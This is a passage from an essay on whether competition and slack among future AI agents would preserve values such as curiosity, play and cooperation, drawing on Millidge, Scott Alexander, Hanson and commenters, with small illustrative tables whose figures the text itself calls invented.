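Competition could protect a minority of explorers. Suppose each season offers one discovery, worth 20 units to the agent that makes it, and exploring uses 2 units. If n explorers are equally likely to succeed, each can expect 20/n units. Exploring is worthwhile until there are ten explorers, so a population would keep about ten whether it had a hundred members or a million. This protects exploration, but the explorers need not be curious; Millidge says that plankton presumably have no values at all.

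He lists several conditions under which cooperation and the values that support it tend to evolve. AI agents might meet some of these conditions better than humans do and others not at all.

| Condition | Why it helps | How AI agents might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | No agent can ignore all the others | One agent might become far stronger than the rest |
| Repeated dealings, with memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Better memories could strengthen this, but agents might merge instead of trading |
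| Gains from cooperation | Partners have something to offer each other | Agents with a single goal each might find little to trade |
| Limited computation | A rule such as "do not steal" uses less effort than judging every case | An agent might work out exactly when cheating pays |

If agents could read each other's thoughts, cheating might disappear. Millidge observes that many human values would then disappear too, because people would no longer need them to keep cooperation stable.

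Most of these conditions concern loyalty and fairness more than play. An agent could benefit from curiosity even if it were alone, so the benefit need not depend on how powerful its neighbours are. The important condition for curiosity is limited computation. This fits the experiment in which a reward for novelty stopped helping a bird once it could plan eight steps ahead.

A commenter on the published talk objected that similar behaviour does not imply similar values. The commenter argued that people follow thousands of learned habits and drop them easily. As a child, the commenter learned to ask their parents for lifts, and stopped once it was no longer useful. Someone who puts on high heels quickly abandons a way of walking they have used for decades. An AI that cooperated or explored only because it worked could stop just as easily, and its behaviour would not be friendship or love of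 discovery. Another commenter compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, but said a world containing only corporations would be dead.

The first commenter also saw a resemblance to an error that Yudkowsky attributes to Schmidhuber, who expected an agent that enjoyed compressing its observations to do science and make art. Such an agent could get much more reward from a machine that encrypted endless strings of zeros and then revealed the key, because each apparently random string would suddenly become very easy to describe. Science and art improve compression more than doing nothing does, but they are not the best way to improve it. In the same way, play and friendship may help an agent compete without being the most competitive options.

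Millidge accepted much of this. He replied that competition can produce good things, as it did in human evolution, but does not always do so, and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans. His argument works well against the claim that competition necessarily destroys what people value. It gives much weaker grounds for expecting play to survive in agents that can redesign themselves, since the animals in his examples could not.

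### Slack as drift or shelter

Slack, meaning weaker competitive pressure, gives a drive room to extend beyond its use. But Millidge expects agents with slack to change at random. Since most random changes make a well-adapted creature worse, the agents would usually lose abilities without gaining anything people value.

Scott Alexander (2020), in *Studies On Slack*, argues that intense competition can also trap evolution, because evolution under perfect competition cannot accept a small loss now for a large gain later. Similarly, water in a puddle cannot reach a deep pit just beyond a small mound, because it never flows uphill. Alexander imagines a planet where an eye needs three parts and is useless until all three are in place. Each part requires rare mutations and makes the animal eat 1% more food.

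If an animal with one part of an eye leaves 1% fewer descendants each generation and the next part takes 1,000 generations to appear, its line will shrink to about 1/23,000 of its original size relative to its rivals. The line will probably die out before the eye is finished, though it might survive that long where there is plenty of food.

This is a strong argument for some slack, but it justifies slack only by its usefulness. A company might give its researchers a free day each week because they sometimes use it to make valuable discoveries. If the discoveries stopped, the company would have no business reason to continue. Such slack would protect idle curiosity only as long as nobody could tell in advance which idle questions would prove valuable.

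Slack can also protect activities that never become useful. Hanson thinks that people today behave in many ways that do not help them reproduce because they are rich enough to resist the old pressures, and he expects their descendants to become poor and adaptive again. But people have used their wealth to play more games and listen to more music, mostly following drives that evolved under harsher conditions rather than drifting at random. Millidge may therefore be right that competition produced these drives, even though slack lets people enjoy them far beyond the point where they are useful.

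AI agents with slack would do the same only if they already had drives worth following. Accurate copying would reduce the drift that worries Millidge, but it would preserve a love of titanium cubes as well as it would preserve a love of play. One participant in the discussion of his talk concluded that neither competition nor slack reliably produces goodness.

### When agents keep, trim or replace a drive

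The same drive could pass through several of these outcomes as computing becomes cheaper. Suppose curiosity brings an agent 5 units a period and uses 2, 1 of them on useless questions. The agent could filter out the useless questions, which uses 3 units at first, or replace curiosity with calculating what to investigate, which uses 12.

| Price of computing | Net gain with full curiosity | With trimmed curiosity | With calculation alone |
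|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 1.0 | −7.0 |
| One fifth | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| One tenth | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Competition favours full curiosity at the original price of calculation, trimmed curiosity at a fifth of that price, and replacing curiosity with calculation at a tenth. Faster rivals and weaker property rights would make the agent act on these small differences sooner. A singleton could pay agents to ignore them. An agent that valued discovery for its own sake could also ignore them if it had secure spare resources. If it could wait safely, it could instead calculate during the race and return to its useless questions afterwards.

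The figures in this example are invented, and the case for each condition rests on argument and analogy. Nobody has watched AI agents compete freely over thousands of generations. Animals provide the longest record of competition, but they cannot inspect or rewrite their own drives. Human economies change faster, but every firm has depended on people who already liked to play.
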